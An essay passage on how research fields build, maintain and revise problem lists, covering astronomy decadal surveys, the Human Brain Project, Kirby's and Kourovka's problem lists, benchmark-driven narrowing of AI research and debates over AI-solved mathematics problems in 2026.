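An unstable mission can also contain stable parts. In 1971 doctors treating childhood leukaemia already had drug combinations that worked for some patients. They agreed to measure success by survival, and hospitals could run trials together. About one in ten of these children survived for at least five years in the early 1960s, compared with about nine in ten today. Doctors achieved much of this by adjusting the doses, timing and combinations of drugs they already had, while the causes of the disease remained largely unknown. A planner in 1971 could reasonably have set dated goals for those trials, even though nobody could set a date for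 curing cancer.

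## Who stands behind a list and how it is revised

Chip makers followed a shared roadmap only as long as the leading companies wanted one. Any list depends on the people who act on it, and often the same people decide when to change it. This can cause trouble, because someone who has spent years on an entry, or raised a billion dollars for it, has reasons to keep it on the list even if it no longer belongs there.

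About once a decade since the 1960s, American astronomers have held a decadal survey to agree on which telescopes and research programmes they want the government to fund. Scientists who study the Earth, the Sun and the planets now hold their own surveys.

### How astronomers reach a ranking

The National Academies, a private non-profit body that advises the US government, run the surveys. According to the Academies' *The Space Science Decadal Surveys* (2015), a survey typically begins with a call for white papers, in which researchers propose scientific goals and the tools to reach them. Specialist panels sort through the proposals. A survey committee then combines the panels' choices into a programme that should fit the expected budget. For the 2020s survey, astronomers sent in 573 white papers on science and 294 on projects and the state of the profession, and 13 panels advised the committee.

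In the 2010 survey, five panels each chose four scientific questions, such as how the universe began. Four other panels then ranked the missions and telescopes that might answer them. Marcia Rieke, an astronomer who had worked on two earlier surveys, explained the reason for this order in the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned in Decadal Planning in Space Science* (2013). She had seen people pick scientific goals to suit a mission they had already selected.

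Nobody ranked the 20 questions themselves. Alan Dressler, who chaired one of the mission panels, thought no group could rank questions from such different specialities. Projects are easier to compare, because people can look at what each would cost, whether the technology is ready and how many of the questions it would help to answer. NASA managers once suggested that the surveys rank only the science and leave the missions to the agency. Most participants at a 2012 workshop thought this was a bad idea and probably impossible. The National Academies proposed a compromise in which a survey describes a "reference mission" to show that a goal is feasible and affordable, and NASA remains free to find a better design.

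The committee can overrule its panels. In 2010 it ranked the Large Synoptic Survey Telescope, a ground-based project, higher than the relevant panel had, because the telescope could study dark energy in a way that complemented a planned space mission. The committee had created that mission, now called the Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope, by combining separate proposals from three groups that needed exactly the same hardware. This gave groups that might otherwise have competed a reason to support the same telescope.

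### Why Congress and the agencies usually follow

US law requires the surveys but doesn't require anyone to follow them. The U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs* requires NASA to commission surveys periodically, with independent cost estimates whenever possible. Another section, *Decadal results* (2010), requires NASA to take the current surveys into account when it submits the president's budget request to Congress.

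Alexander (2017), in *Selling Priorities in Space Science*, gave four reasons why the surveys carry so much weight: broad participation that leads to consensus, a basis in fundamental scientific goals, a ranked list of programmes, and plans for handling surprises. He drew on his own notes from 1980 to 2012 and on interviews with about 50 officials and scientists who had played key roles in the surveys, so this is an account by insiders of why their method works. But the ranking plausibly does matter, because few members of Congress can judge whether X-ray astronomy deserves more money than infrared astronomy, and a ranking lets them rely on the astronomers' judgement.

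Even so, a survey needs people to defend it. Fiona Harrison, a former chair of the National Academies' Space Studies Board, told SpaceNews that she had considered it part of her job to explain the surveys' value to Congress.

The 2010 survey ranked the Roman telescope first among large space missions. According to Space Daily's *Trump targeted the Roman Space Telescope for cancellation or crippling cuts* (2026), President Trump proposed cancelling it in three budgets and cutting it severely in a fourth. Congress funded it each time. At the end of August 2026, the House science committee's Democrats celebrated its successful launch in *Ranking Members Lofgren, Foushee Congratulate NASA and Partners* (2026).

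The ranking may have mattered less than this record suggests. NASA Watch reported that Congress cut NASA's science budget for 2026 by 1.1%, although the White House had proposed a 47% cut. Legislators were therefore protecting NASA's science as a whole, including work that no survey had ranked highly.

A high ranking also failed to save CMB-S4, a planned experiment to study the oldest light in the universe, partly from Antarctica. Astronomers ranked it highly in 2021, and in 2023 a panel of particle physicists made it their highest priority for construction. In July 2025 the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced that they could "no longer support" it, according to the CMB-S4 project. Scientific American's *The U.S. Just Axed Its Boldest Cosmology Experiment in Generations* links the decision to years of concern about decaying Antarctic facilities and to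 uncertain federal budgets.

Congress and an agency can also disagree about how closely to follow a survey. heise online's *The end of the Thirty Meter Telescope* describes how astronomers wanted two giant ground-based telescopes, but NSF proposed funding only one. By March 2026 Congress had told NSF to take both projects to the final design phase, according to the National Academies' *Committee on Astronomy and Astrophysics Concluding Session* (2026).

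### What the losers get

Before the 2020 survey, NASA had teams design four large space telescopes. LUVOIR and HabEx would study planets around other stars, among other things, while Lynx would observe X-rays and Origins far-infrared light. The survey committee endorsed none of the four designs. According to SpaceNews, it concluded that LUVOIR would cost $17 billion and might not be ready until the 2050s, and that HabEx fell short of the scientific goals. It recommended a telescope between the two in size, which would cost about $11 billion and launch in the early 2040s. Five years after starting work on that telescope, NASA would begin to study X-ray and far-infrared missions costing $3 billion to $5 billion each.

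Scott Gaudi, a leader of the HabEx study, was pleased with the outcome. He told Aerospace America that he had wanted a bold vision, and that the only thing better than a recommendation for his own telescope was a decision to choose them all. But the winning telescope would do much of what he had planned for HabEx, so his reaction is weak evidence of loyalty to the survey. The X-ray and far-infrared astronomers had more reason to be disappointed. One of the panels in the National Academies' *Pathways to Discovery in Astronomy and Astrophysics for the 2020s* (2023) had argued that neither an X-ray nor a far-infrared mission would be enough alone and had asked for a joint programme, but the survey put their missions in line for later.

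The National Academies allowed the 2020 survey committee to reconsider projects that earlier surveys had recommended but nobody had built. The Academies also advise committees to publish their panels' reports and, in some cases, to name the projects they rejected and explain why.

The National Academies see this openness as essential to buy-in. Astronomers who feel they never had a fair hearing may go to Congress by themselves, and a survey loses influence once legislators hear several groups contradicting it. A group that ranks poorly therefore has a selfish reason to accept the result, because if its members undermine this decade's ranking, they can't expect other astronomers to respect the next one, which might favour them.

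### The Human Brain Project

Neuroscientists in Europe had no such arrangement when they quarrelled over the Human Brain Project. In 2013 the European Commission chose it as one of two flagship research projects, each with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, led its consortium of more than 80 institutions. His best-known aim was to simulate an entire human brain on a supercomputer.

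Many neuroscientists thought the Human Brain Project's plan to simulate the brain was premature, because nobody knew enough about how the brain works to say what the simulation should include. In 2014 the project's leaders removed cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces thought and behaviour, from the core programme planned for the next phase. They expected its researchers to find money through partner projects instead.

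In July 2014 more than 150 neuroscientists sent an open letter to the Commission, and hundreds more signed later. They criticised the project's narrow approach and the way its leaders ran it, and asked for an independent review of both. They said that if the Commission didn't act, they would refuse to apply for partner projects and urge their colleagues to do the same.

The project appointed a mediator, Wolfgang Marquardt, who headed a large German research centre. In March 2015 his committee agreed with much of the criticism. The project replaced its three-person executive committee, which included Markram, with a larger board and brought cognitive neuroscience back into the core programme. Its leaders gradually focused more on shared tools, such as brain atlases and computing services. By the time the project ended in 2023, it had produced detailed maps of the human brain but had not simulated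 a whole one.

### Commitment or only signatures

More than 80 institutions had joined the Human Brain Project when it started, but this didn't necessarily mean that their researchers supported it. The institutions were joining a bid for a great deal of money, and a university can sign up for a share of the budget even if most of its neuroscientists doubt the goal or have never heard of the plan.

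The open letter was also a collection of signatures, and signing a letter requires little sacrifice. The threat to refuse funding was more serious because the signatories would have had to give something up to carry it out. This suggests judging the support for any list by what its supporters have given up for it. An astronomer who stays quiet after losing a $5 billion telescope has shown more commitment than someone who endorses a document that already includes their own work. By this test, the names on the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of AI safety research priorities, are weak evidence that anyone will change projects.

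Astronomers consulted widely, but their subject also makes agreement easier. A large telescope such as Hubble serves many different projects, so astronomers could all support building it without agreeing on which question mattered most. By contrast, a detailed simulation of the brain was useful mainly to people who accepted a particular view of how to understand the brain. More meetings might have revealed the disagreement over that view earlier, but they could hardly have resolved it.

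Astronomers also had several rounds to build trust. People who lose a one-off competition for a billion euros have no later ranking to protect. A young field writing its first list is in a similar position, unless its members expect a second.

Consultation probably produces some commitment when people see how the organisers used their proposals, know why any were rejected and expect another chance to make their case. Comparing two programmes can't show which of these conditions matters most. But strong commitment also makes a list harder to correct.

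### When commitment gets in the way of revision

To prevent this, the 2007 survey for Earth science included decision rules, which say in advance how priorities should change if circumstances do. Under these rules, a mission would lose priority if its cost rose by 10%, and NASA would cancel it if the rise was "substantial". The survey put the cost of the top mission at about $300 million. By the 2012 workshop, the mission's budget was about $900 million and it was still first in the queue. Richard Anthes, who led the survey, told the National Research Council that the rules had been naive and that planners needed cost estimates accurate to one significant digit.

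The rules may also have failed because few people wanted to apply them. The National Academies say people are generally unwilling to scale back or cancel large projects during development, and that this can badly damage other programmes. A 2016 review of the astronomy survey similarly found that the increasingly expensive top projects were producing outstanding breakthroughs but squeezing medium-sized projects that astronomers had also ranked highly (Thomas 2016, *Decadal Survey Midterm Assessment Highlights Dilemmas of Game-Changing Astronomy*).

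A fixed ten-year cycle can also miss discoveries. Evidence that the universe's expansion is accelerating emerged while astronomers were preparing the survey for the 2000s, too late for them to rethink their priorities in cosmology until the next one. US law now has NASA ask each survey committee to name events that would justify reopening its priorities. But reviewers don't routinely reopen them. Under the terms of the National Academies' *Review of Progress Toward the Decadal Survey Pathways to Discovery*, which covers the first half of the 2020s, reviewers can recommend better ways to carry out the programme but should not alter its scientific priorities.

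This is a sensible rule for telescopes that take 20 years to plan and build. If astronomers changed their order of priority every two years, they might never finish one. Mathematicians have no hardware to protect, so they can change their lists more freely, but how often they revise them still matters.

### Three editions of Kirby's list

Rob Kirby's career began with a problem from someone else's list. In August 1976 he started collecting problems in low-dimensional topology, which covers knots, surfaces and shapes of up to four dimensions. He gathered suggestions by phone, by letter and at conferences, and published about 80 problems in 1978. He told Quanta Magazine that he had been "more inclusive than exclusive" but was "pretty much the final arbiter".

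Within a few years the list was nearly out of date, because work Kirby couldn't have planned for changed which questions people thought worth asking. In 1981 Michael Freedman proved a four-dimensional version of the Poincaré conjecture. The next year William Thurston published a conjecture about how to classify three-dimensional shapes, and Simon Donaldson brought new methods from geometry into the study of four-dimensional ones.

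He didn't start to overhaul the list until 1993, partly because compiling lists wasn't his main job. By then he could use email, and the new edition grew to 415 problems.

| Edition | Problems | Who chose them | Years since the previous edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | About 80 | Kirby, after consulting colleagues | None |
| 1997 | 415 | Kirby, with many contributors | 19 |
| 2026 | Close to 400 | 14 editors, with several hundred contributors | 29 |

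Inanç Baykur and Daniel Ruberman began collecting problems for a third edition around 2013. The field had become too big for one person to judge, and they wanted a more communal list. *K3* describes the workshop in October and November 2023 where Baykur, Kirby, Ruberman and about 35 other mathematicians did much of the work. Small groups discussed each proposal until they agreed on whether to include it and how to word it, and the discussion often changed the question. Another participant then had to second the written version before it went to the editors.

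The participants finished about 230 problems in a week. They also went through the 1997 list and kept only a small share of the problems that were still open. Most of the old problems were unsolved, but mathematicians had lost interest in many of them. Baykur, Kirby and Ruberman's *K3* (2026) gives a separate list of the problems kept from 1997.

Sharing the work brought in more expertise, but the work was still slow. Baykur and Ruberman had hoped to publish by the end of 2024, and the publisher later set a date of June 2026. Kirby finished his second edition about four years after starting it. The new list took about 13 years from when the collecting began, a period that included the pandemic.

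Making a problem list influential is harder than writing down the problems. According to AIM's *The Importance of a Problem List* (2026), participants in ordinary workshops at the American Institute of Mathematics produce between eight and 48 open problems in about three hours. Topologists had compiled several specialised lists since 1997, but Baykur and colleagues write that none was comprehensive enough to have the influence of Kirby's. Topologists paid attention to Kirby's lists because the lists covered the whole field and their colleagues were reading them too.

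Kirby's first list also suggests that buy-in doesn't always require a formal process. He had no panels, votes or seconding, yet his list helped set the field's agenda for decades, even after new discoveries had overtaken much of it. He knew many of the people in a small field, and they trusted his taste. A young field with a widely trusted figure might do the same, but members of rival schools may not agree on whom to trust.

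### A live list or a dated document

While preparing the third edition, the editors debated whether to keep an online version up to date. Updating it would extend the life of the list. Topologists had waited 19 years for a correction to the first edition.

Baykur saw drawbacks in a web page that editors keep rewriting, because later readers can't easily see what people once considered important or which predictions turned out wrong. He valued the first two lists as historical records of how mathematicians thought about their subject in the 1970s and the 1990s, and he wanted a similar record of the present.

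A fixed edition also helps people get credit for their solutions. In their account of the workshop, Baykur and colleagues say that publication gives authors a "document of record" to point to when they solve a problem. Without one, the editors could reword, renumber or drop problem 4.20 after a student solves it, and a hiring committee that looks it up may find a different question or none at all.

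Publishing dated editions, keeping the old ones available and recording what changed can solve many of these difficulties. But somebody still has to keep reading the literature and answering letters for as long as the list lasts, and mathematicians get more credit for proving theorems than for maintaining lists.

### The Kourovka Notebook

Group theorists, who study the algebraic structures that describe symmetry, have done this work for more than 60 years. At a 1965 symposium in Kourovka, a village in the Urals, Mikhail Kargapolov proposed publishing a collection of unsolved problems. Editors have published a new issue every two to four years since. The 21st, *Unsolved Problems in Group Theory. The Kourovka Notebook* (Khukhro and Mazurov, 2026), adds 150 problems to those of earlier issues. More than 500 people have contributed.

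Every problem has a permanent number. Problem 1.3, from the first issue, is still open under that number. When someone solves a problem, the editors mark it with an asterisk, summarise the answer and say where to find it. After a while they move it from the open problems to an archive at the back. In rare cases they remove a problem at its author's request, because it was badly conceived or no longer matters, and leave a gap in the numbering.

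The editors can also record partial answers, which a simple label of "solved" or "unsolved" would hide. Problem 2.45(b) includes a two-part conjecture that a certain group is finite and that its size divides a power of a given number. The editors comment that a mathematician has found counterexamples to the second part, while the first remains open.

Khukhro and Mazurov write that perhaps the most striking sign of the notebook's success is that more than three-quarters of the problems in the first two issues have been solved. This shows that people kept good records. But group theorists have had about 60 years to work on those problems, and nobody knows how many they would have solved without the notebook.

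The latest issue has a new symbol for solutions that an AI system has proposed and no mathematician has confirmed. The editors tell readers to treat these problems as unsolved and invite them to check the proposed solutions. They will mark a problem as solved if a reader confirms its solution, and delete the solution if a reader finds a mistake. Mathematicians have confirmed some AI solutions to old problems, including problem 3.46, which dates from 1969. Many other proposals in the issue were still unchecked.

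A problem's meaning can change when other people adapt it, even if its number is permanent. In January 2026, volunteers were preparing Kourovka problems for translation into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Stephan (2026) explained in *Kourovka* that some problems were too vague to translate because the reader only had to "describe" something. He had Google's Gemini model write precise questions instead, warned that these were essentially Gemini's own, and labelled them so that other volunteers could recognise them. Without such labels, someone might answer one of Gemini's questions and receive credit for solving a problem from the 1960s.

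### Rebuilding a list by machine

Software could perhaps take over the labour of maintaining a list. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Rebuilding a Field's Open-Problem Catalog from the Literature*, tried this with two catalogues they had compiled themselves, one of 1,053 problems in database research and one of 1,000 in AI research. They left the catalogues unchanged and built a separate record of evidence from published papers. They used a language model to process titles and abstracts, match papers to problems, and classify whether each paper advanced, solved or refuted a problem.

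The system found 770 relevant papers that the catalogue didn't cite and linked them to 336 of the database problems. In the original catalogue, 72 of the open database problems appeared to have nobody working on them, and the new evidence reduced this to 38. The older figure would have misled a funder looking for neglected questions.

The model was much worse at judging whether a problem was closed. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru checked all 41 of its "solves" and "refutes" verdicts and found nine correct, 30 partly correct and two wrong. Only one of the seven "solves" verdicts closed the central question, and none of the 34 "refutes" verdicts disproved an open problem.

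The model's most common mistake, in nine cases, was to treat a paper showing that current methods fail as proof that something was impossible, although a better method might still succeed. In another six cases, the paper had settled only a special case of the problem. Precise wording helped. Five of the eight correct refutations in the AI catalogue concerned problems whose descriptions named a specific claim.

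Mandarapu and Kunkunuru conclude that software should propose changes of status, with evidence, but never make them. Their study is limited because one of them judged the verdicts with a model's help, without reading the full papers, and because they can't say how many real solutions the system missed. A system that read whole papers would probably make fewer mistakes. But an editor could follow their rule in far less time than it would take to read the literature. Among 3,856 links between papers and problems, the model returned 41 verdicts that a problem was closed, and it suggested only four changes of status for an editor to check.

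### How often to revise

Frequent revision keeps a list accurate but can make it less useful as a shared reference. Suppose that each year 5% of the open problems on a list are solved or become pointless. After four years, the longest usual gap between Kourovka issues, about 19% of the original entries will be out of date. After 19 years, the gap between Kirby's first two editions, about 62% will be.

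Suppose that editors drop 10% of a list's entries every year because their tastes have changed. A student who begins a five-year project on a listed problem has a 41% chance of seeing the problem dropped before the project ends. A future employer may then be less impressed by the work, even though the mathematics may be just as good.

Editors can update a problem's status as soon as they have checked the evidence, and change the selection or ranking only on dates announced in advance. A student working on a problem that someone else has solved is better off hearing about it at once. Dropping an open problem, however, is the editors' choice, and it can disrupt the plans of people who expected the problem to stay on the list. When editors correct a problem's wording, they can keep the old version beside the new one.

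The Kourovka editors nearly follow this policy, but it suits them partly because they don't rank their problems and have room for thousands. A funder with money for only three telescopes has to drop good projects. The policy also works best in fields where open problems tend to stay worth solving. In a young field, the original selection is more likely to be wrong, and editors who wait ten years to change it may keep newcomers working on badly chosen problems for most of that time. Editors in such a field could revise more often at first and promise anyone already working on an entry that it will keep its number, record and credit, even if it loses its priority.

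## How lists narrow a field

Regular revision can remove entries that are wrong or out of date, but it doesn't help when a list draws too much attention to good problems. Researchers who read the same list, trust the same evidence and compete for the same credit may neglect other questions. Misplaced prestige can cause this, as it did for the ten researchers with two problems, but fields also narrow in less obvious ways.

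### Agreeing too early

In 1954 the gastroenterologist E. D. Palmer examined stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living there. Most doctors gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers and blamed stomach acid instead. But Palmer had used a stain that shows the ulcer-causing bacterium poorly. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the idea in the early 1980s and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

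The philosopher Kevin Zollman opened *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) with this episode because he wanted to explain how sensible researchers can go wrong together. In his model, which builds on work by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, each scientist uses whichever of two methods currently looks better. The scientists share their results with their contacts, update their beliefs and choose again. They learn about a method only while somebody is using it. If a run of unlucky results persuades everyone that the better method is worse, nobody tries it again, so nobody discovers the mistake.

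A small example shows why contacts matter. Six researchers know that method A works half the time and that method B works either 45% or 55% of the time. B's true rate is 55%, but they don't know this. Three of them think there is a 65% chance that B is better, so they each try it ten times. The other three doubt that B is better and use A. Each success with B multiplies the odds that it is better by 55/45, and each failure divides them by the same number.

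If all six share their results, the three who use B judge it by the same 30 trials. They all give up if B succeeds 13 times or fewer, which happens about 14% of the time. If the six instead sit in a ring, with users of A and B alternating, they see only their own and their neighbours' results. Each user of B then has to rely on their own ten trials and has about a 10% chance of giving up. The chance that all three give up in the first round is about one in a thousand.

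Zollman's simulations showed the same trade-off over many rounds. Communities with fewer connections were slower but more often right. Scientists with strong initial opinions also protected the community, because they kept testing an unpopular method for longer. But when he combined strong opinions with few connections, the disagreement lasted so long that the community did badly.

Publishing a list that ranks approaches, or describes one as having failed, gives all its readers the same verdict at once.

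In *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) later found that extra connections do harm only when learning is hard, because the community is small, each scientist runs few trials or the methods are nearly equal. In the example above, if each scientist ran 100 trials instead of ten, the connected group's risk would fall from 14% to about 3%. Frey and Šešelja (2020) changed several of Zollman's other assumptions and got very different results depending on the conditions.

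This is a weak argument against sharing information in general, but a reasonable warning for young fields, which often have few people and little data. Even the ulcer story fits the model only loosely, because Palmer's problem was a faulty test, not bad luck, and no problem list was involved. List editors can guard against the danger with little effort by stating how much evidence supports a verdict and by keeping entries open for approaches that most people have abandoned.

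### Searching where the light is

The streetlight effect is the tendency to search where it is easiest to look, even when the thing sought is elsewhere. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) tested whether accurate data can cause this effect. Participants in an online experiment chose among projects of unknown value. When the researchers revealed the value of a project that was attractive but not the best, average payoffs were 17% lower than with no data, and the chance of finding the best project was 54% lower.

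People can do worse with more information. Suppose five people each choose one of five options in each of three rounds. They know that one option pays 10, one pays 6 and three pay 1, but not which is which, and they see one another's results. With no other information, they have to guess in the first round, and there is a 67% chance that at least one of them finds the best option. Everyone can then choose it in the later rounds. Each person earns more than 21 on average over the three rounds.

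Now someone tells them which option pays 6. Taking it every time earns 18. A person who tries an unknown option first, and goes back to the 6 if that option pays less, earns only 17.25 on average. So everyone takes the 6, and nobody finds the 10. Exploring would raise the other four people's combined earnings by 8, but the explorer would lose 0.75 on average.

Hoelzemann and colleagues found a similar pattern in genetics, where data on moderately promising genes delayed valuable discoveries by an average of 1.6 years. They call this evidence suggestive because scientists don't receive data at random.

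Some machine-learning researchers think their field searches this way. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2023), Kyunghyun Cho complained that people focus far too much on simple problems whose answers are easy to check. Those problems also have the most data, so researchers can test ideas quickly and their models work well from the start. He wanted more work on problems where each attempt is expensive. Andrew Gordon Wilson, another contributor, blamed a herd mentality, with too many people working on essentially the same thing.

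A list can draw more attention to some problems than to others. One entry might come with a dataset, partial results and an exact success criterion, while a more important one gets a vague paragraph because nobody can yet state it well. Precise wording helps people recognise a solution, but it can also draw them away from problems they can't yet state precisely.

The harm from sharing information depends on which option people learn about, so hiding information is not the remedy. If the five people in the example had learned the location of an option that pays 1, their chance of finding the best one in the first round would have risen from 67% to 76%. A list that records dead ends can therefore widen a search. Research also differs from choosing among separate boxes, because work on a well-understood problem sometimes produces a tool for a less understood one.

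### Chess and the racing fruit flies

AI researchers used to call chess the *Drosophila* of their field, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed to study heredity. Chess had exact rules, a clear winner and a reputation for demanding intelligence. Many researchers hoped to learn something about how people think by building a machine that could play it well.

The historian Nathan Ensmenger examined the comparison between chess and the fruit fly in *Is Chess the Drosophila of Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). In 1950 Claude Shannon wrote that a chess program could either examine every possible move to a certain depth or pick out a few promising lines, as strong human players seem to. The selective approach was closer to the original purpose. But programmers competed in tournaments, and by the 1970s exhaustive search on faster computers was winning them. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world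 champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could examine about 200 million positions a second.

Ensmenger argues that chess gave AI a productive research programme, but that the programme concentrated on a narrow set of search techniques and taught people little about human thought. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, compared this work to geneticists spending decades breeding fruit flies to race, which would have produced some science but mostly very fast flies.

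Chess can be played well without exhaustive search. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, using one general method for all three. Researchers could have pursued learning earlier, but the computers of the 1970s would have given them little chance of winning, and the tournaments favoured methods that could win the following year.

### From a divided field to a monoculture

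Benchmarks later had the same effect on most of AI that tournaments had on chess. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had paid for much of the early work and seen many promises fail. In 1966, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert were optimistic enough to ask a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025, *The Benchmarking Epistemology*). By the late 1980s DARPA needed a way to tell whether its grants were producing progress, so it adopted benchmarks, and it had enough money to make them the norm.

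Koch and Peterson (2024) describe the consequences in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, which draws on interviews and computational analyses of the field's history. Before benchmarks, AI had rival schools and no agreed way to compare them, so it was still a young field after 30 years. Benchmarks gave researchers a shared standard for what counted as a contribution, so newcomers could join quickly and funders could see what they were getting. But a new approach usually scores worse at first than a mature one, so researchers had less and less reason to try new approaches. Koch and Peterson argue that the field became a monoculture devoted to making neural networks larger, and that this held back work on explaining what AI systems do, reducing their harms and cutting their energy use.

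People who lived through the change disagree about it. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 26 researchers in natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with human language. Senior researchers remembered a small, trusting community where everybody knew each other and DARPA funded work without requiring results. One recalled that the agency wanted to run the metrics every year after Anthony Tether became its director in 2001. Some missed the risky projects, while others were glad that the field had dropped techniques that were admired for their elegance but worked poorly.

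The old way of judging work might not have survived anyway. The number of people publishing at the field's main venues each year grew from 715 in 1980 to 17,829 in 2022, which is too many to keep track of by talking at conferences. Some interviewees thought benchmarks had spread because researchers needed a substitute for personal contact.

Nearly everyone interviewed found benchmarks increasingly insufficient, though many still considered them necessary. Several complained that reviewers treat a higher score as sufficient reason to publish and accept little else. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, points out that a score can rise without anyone learning why, because researchers often change several parts of a system at once and the effects may offset one another. He suggests that researchers first state a hypothesis about how a system works, predict a pattern that should appear if the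 hypothesis is right, and design an experiment to look for that pattern.

The strongest evidence for benchmarks comes from the same history. Few computer vision specialists used neural networks in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered one in the annual ImageNet competition. The correct label was missing from their network's top five guesses for 15.3% of the pictures, against 26.2% for the next best team. Anyone could read the scores, so they didn't have to persuade sceptical reviewers that their approach was promising. Within a few years most of the field had switched to neural networks.

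Systems that did better on ImageNet also tended to do better on new photographs. Recht and colleagues (2019) collected new images by ImageNet's original procedure and tested many existing systems on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, so the original test had overstated how good the systems were, but they stayed in nearly the same order.

But benchmarks had also delayed neural networks. Some of the researchers Gururaja and colleagues interviewed blamed the long neglect of the approach on funders who wouldn't support ideas that scored badly at first. A benchmark could show that a method was better only once the method was good enough to win, so the years of work before that needed funding that didn't depend on scores. Hinton's group had help from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which began funding a small programme under his leadership in 2004.

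It is hard to say whether the monoculture did more harm than good. Deep learning has produced systems that now solve famous problems in mathematics, and nobody can observe what a more varied field would have achieved. Benchmarks were also only one cause of the monoculture. Some interviewees described researchers choosing methods that were easy to implement in the software everyone shared, which would have pushed the field toward similar methods even without a leaderboard.

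### When answers empty a field

A benchmark score can rise without anyone understanding why, and mathematicians have found that proofs can also leave gaps in understanding. William Thurston, the topologist whose conjecture helped make Kirby's first list outdated, began his career in the early 1970s by studying foliations, which divide a shape into layers like the pages of a book. He solved one major problem after another, and within a few years people were leaving the subject. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he recalled that mathematicians were advising students to avoid foliations because he was cleaning out the subject, and that some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field.

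Thurston thought the field still had good questions, and he gave two reasons why people had left it. The first was that he had written his proofs in the usual dense style, for readers who already shared his background, which made it hard for outsiders to get in. The second was that he had supposed his colleagues wanted only answers, when they also wanted to understand the subject for themselves and their careers depended on proving theorems of their own.

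William Thurston behaved differently when he turned from foliations to three-dimensional shapes. He circulated notes, explained the background at length and left many results for others to prove, and the subject grew. This comparison rests on his own memory, and the two subjects differed in other ways, but later events support his view that foliations weren't exhausted. In the 1980s his former student David Gabai used them to solve important problems about knots and three-dimensional shapes.

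The conduct of AI companies has raised the same worry on a larger scale. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven on the Clay institute's list. Thousands of AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages, according to the Korean news site iNews24 (Hong, 2026). Three days later 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration against the companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. Tao posted the text on his blog under the title *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). By 16 September more than 7,200 people had signed the declaration.

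The medallists wrote that solving problems is only a tool and a proxy for understanding, and that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could destroy the ground from which new ideas grow. Terence Tao, one of the 25, had explained part of the mechanism at a congress in July. According to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), he said that someone has to find a proof, check it, explain it and persuade other people to use it, and that the most successful results eventually reach textbooks. AI systems are good at finding and checking proofs. Engineers and physicists mostly rely on the textbooks, and so do AI systems, which learned from centuries of them.

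Tao (2026) argued in *Math 2.0*, a set of slides from October, that solved problems were a largely accurate proxy for understanding while proofs were scarce. Proving a hard theorem usually required understanding a good deal first. Once someone can get a proof without that understanding, counting proofs no longer measures it.

In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) argues that even when answers are correct, people outside mathematics have reason to care about understanding, because without it they can't work out which answers they need. On his view, nobody can treat mathematics as a service that takes questions and returns answers, because asking a useful question already requires some mathematics.

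Other mathematicians objected to the declaration. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, agreed that there is a crisis and that people learn from problems they fail to solve. But in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he says that many mathematicians, including himself, care about understanding largely because it helps them solve problems. He didn't want to tell them that their temperament was wrong. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind noted that mathematicians have always used theorems they don't fully understand. He expects them to build on machine proofs in the same way.

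An AI system's answer has also opened up a subject. After OpenAI's model found a counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture, people used ideas from it to settle the sum-product problem about a week later. Alex Kontorovich, who describes this in Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), called it the most interesting thing about the result. People could read the counterexample and reuse its method, which they can't yet do with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, since it appeared only as computer code. The damage therefore probably depends less on who or what finds an answer than on whether anyone explains it.

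### Problems as drinking water

A field can also run short of problems worth listing. Tao (2026) warned in September that people are using up the supply of good open problems without renewing it. Mathematicians can always invent more questions, such as asking for a very distant digit of pi, but most are too easy, hopelessly hard or unconnected to anything else.

A good problem lies just beyond what current methods can do, and mathematicians find such problems partly by knowing what is hard. AI systems have made that less clear in many areas. Tao (2026) added in another post that AI companies make this worse by not publishing their failures, so nobody else can tell which problems AI still can't solve. He thinks promising problems are now the scarce resource. Even a rumour that someone is working on one can set off a huge AI effort, which may solve the problem before the original project has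 reached its potential. This gives researchers a reason to keep their work secret.

Tao's warning is notable because he had long been optimistic about AI. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only a few months earlier.

The dispute over the Navier–Stokes result illustrates researchers' fear that others will take their ideas. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a result on the related Euler equations the night before OpenAI's announcement. Hong reports that Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up the problem after hearing about his and Alpöge's work, and of imitating an approach the two had spent months developing. OpenAI denied having had access to his research. Whoever is right, a graduate student who reads about the dispute may decide not to share ideas.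 In *Mathematics is a subject for the young* (2026), Buckmaster calls on senior mathematicians to protect young researchers' ideas and recognise their contributions.

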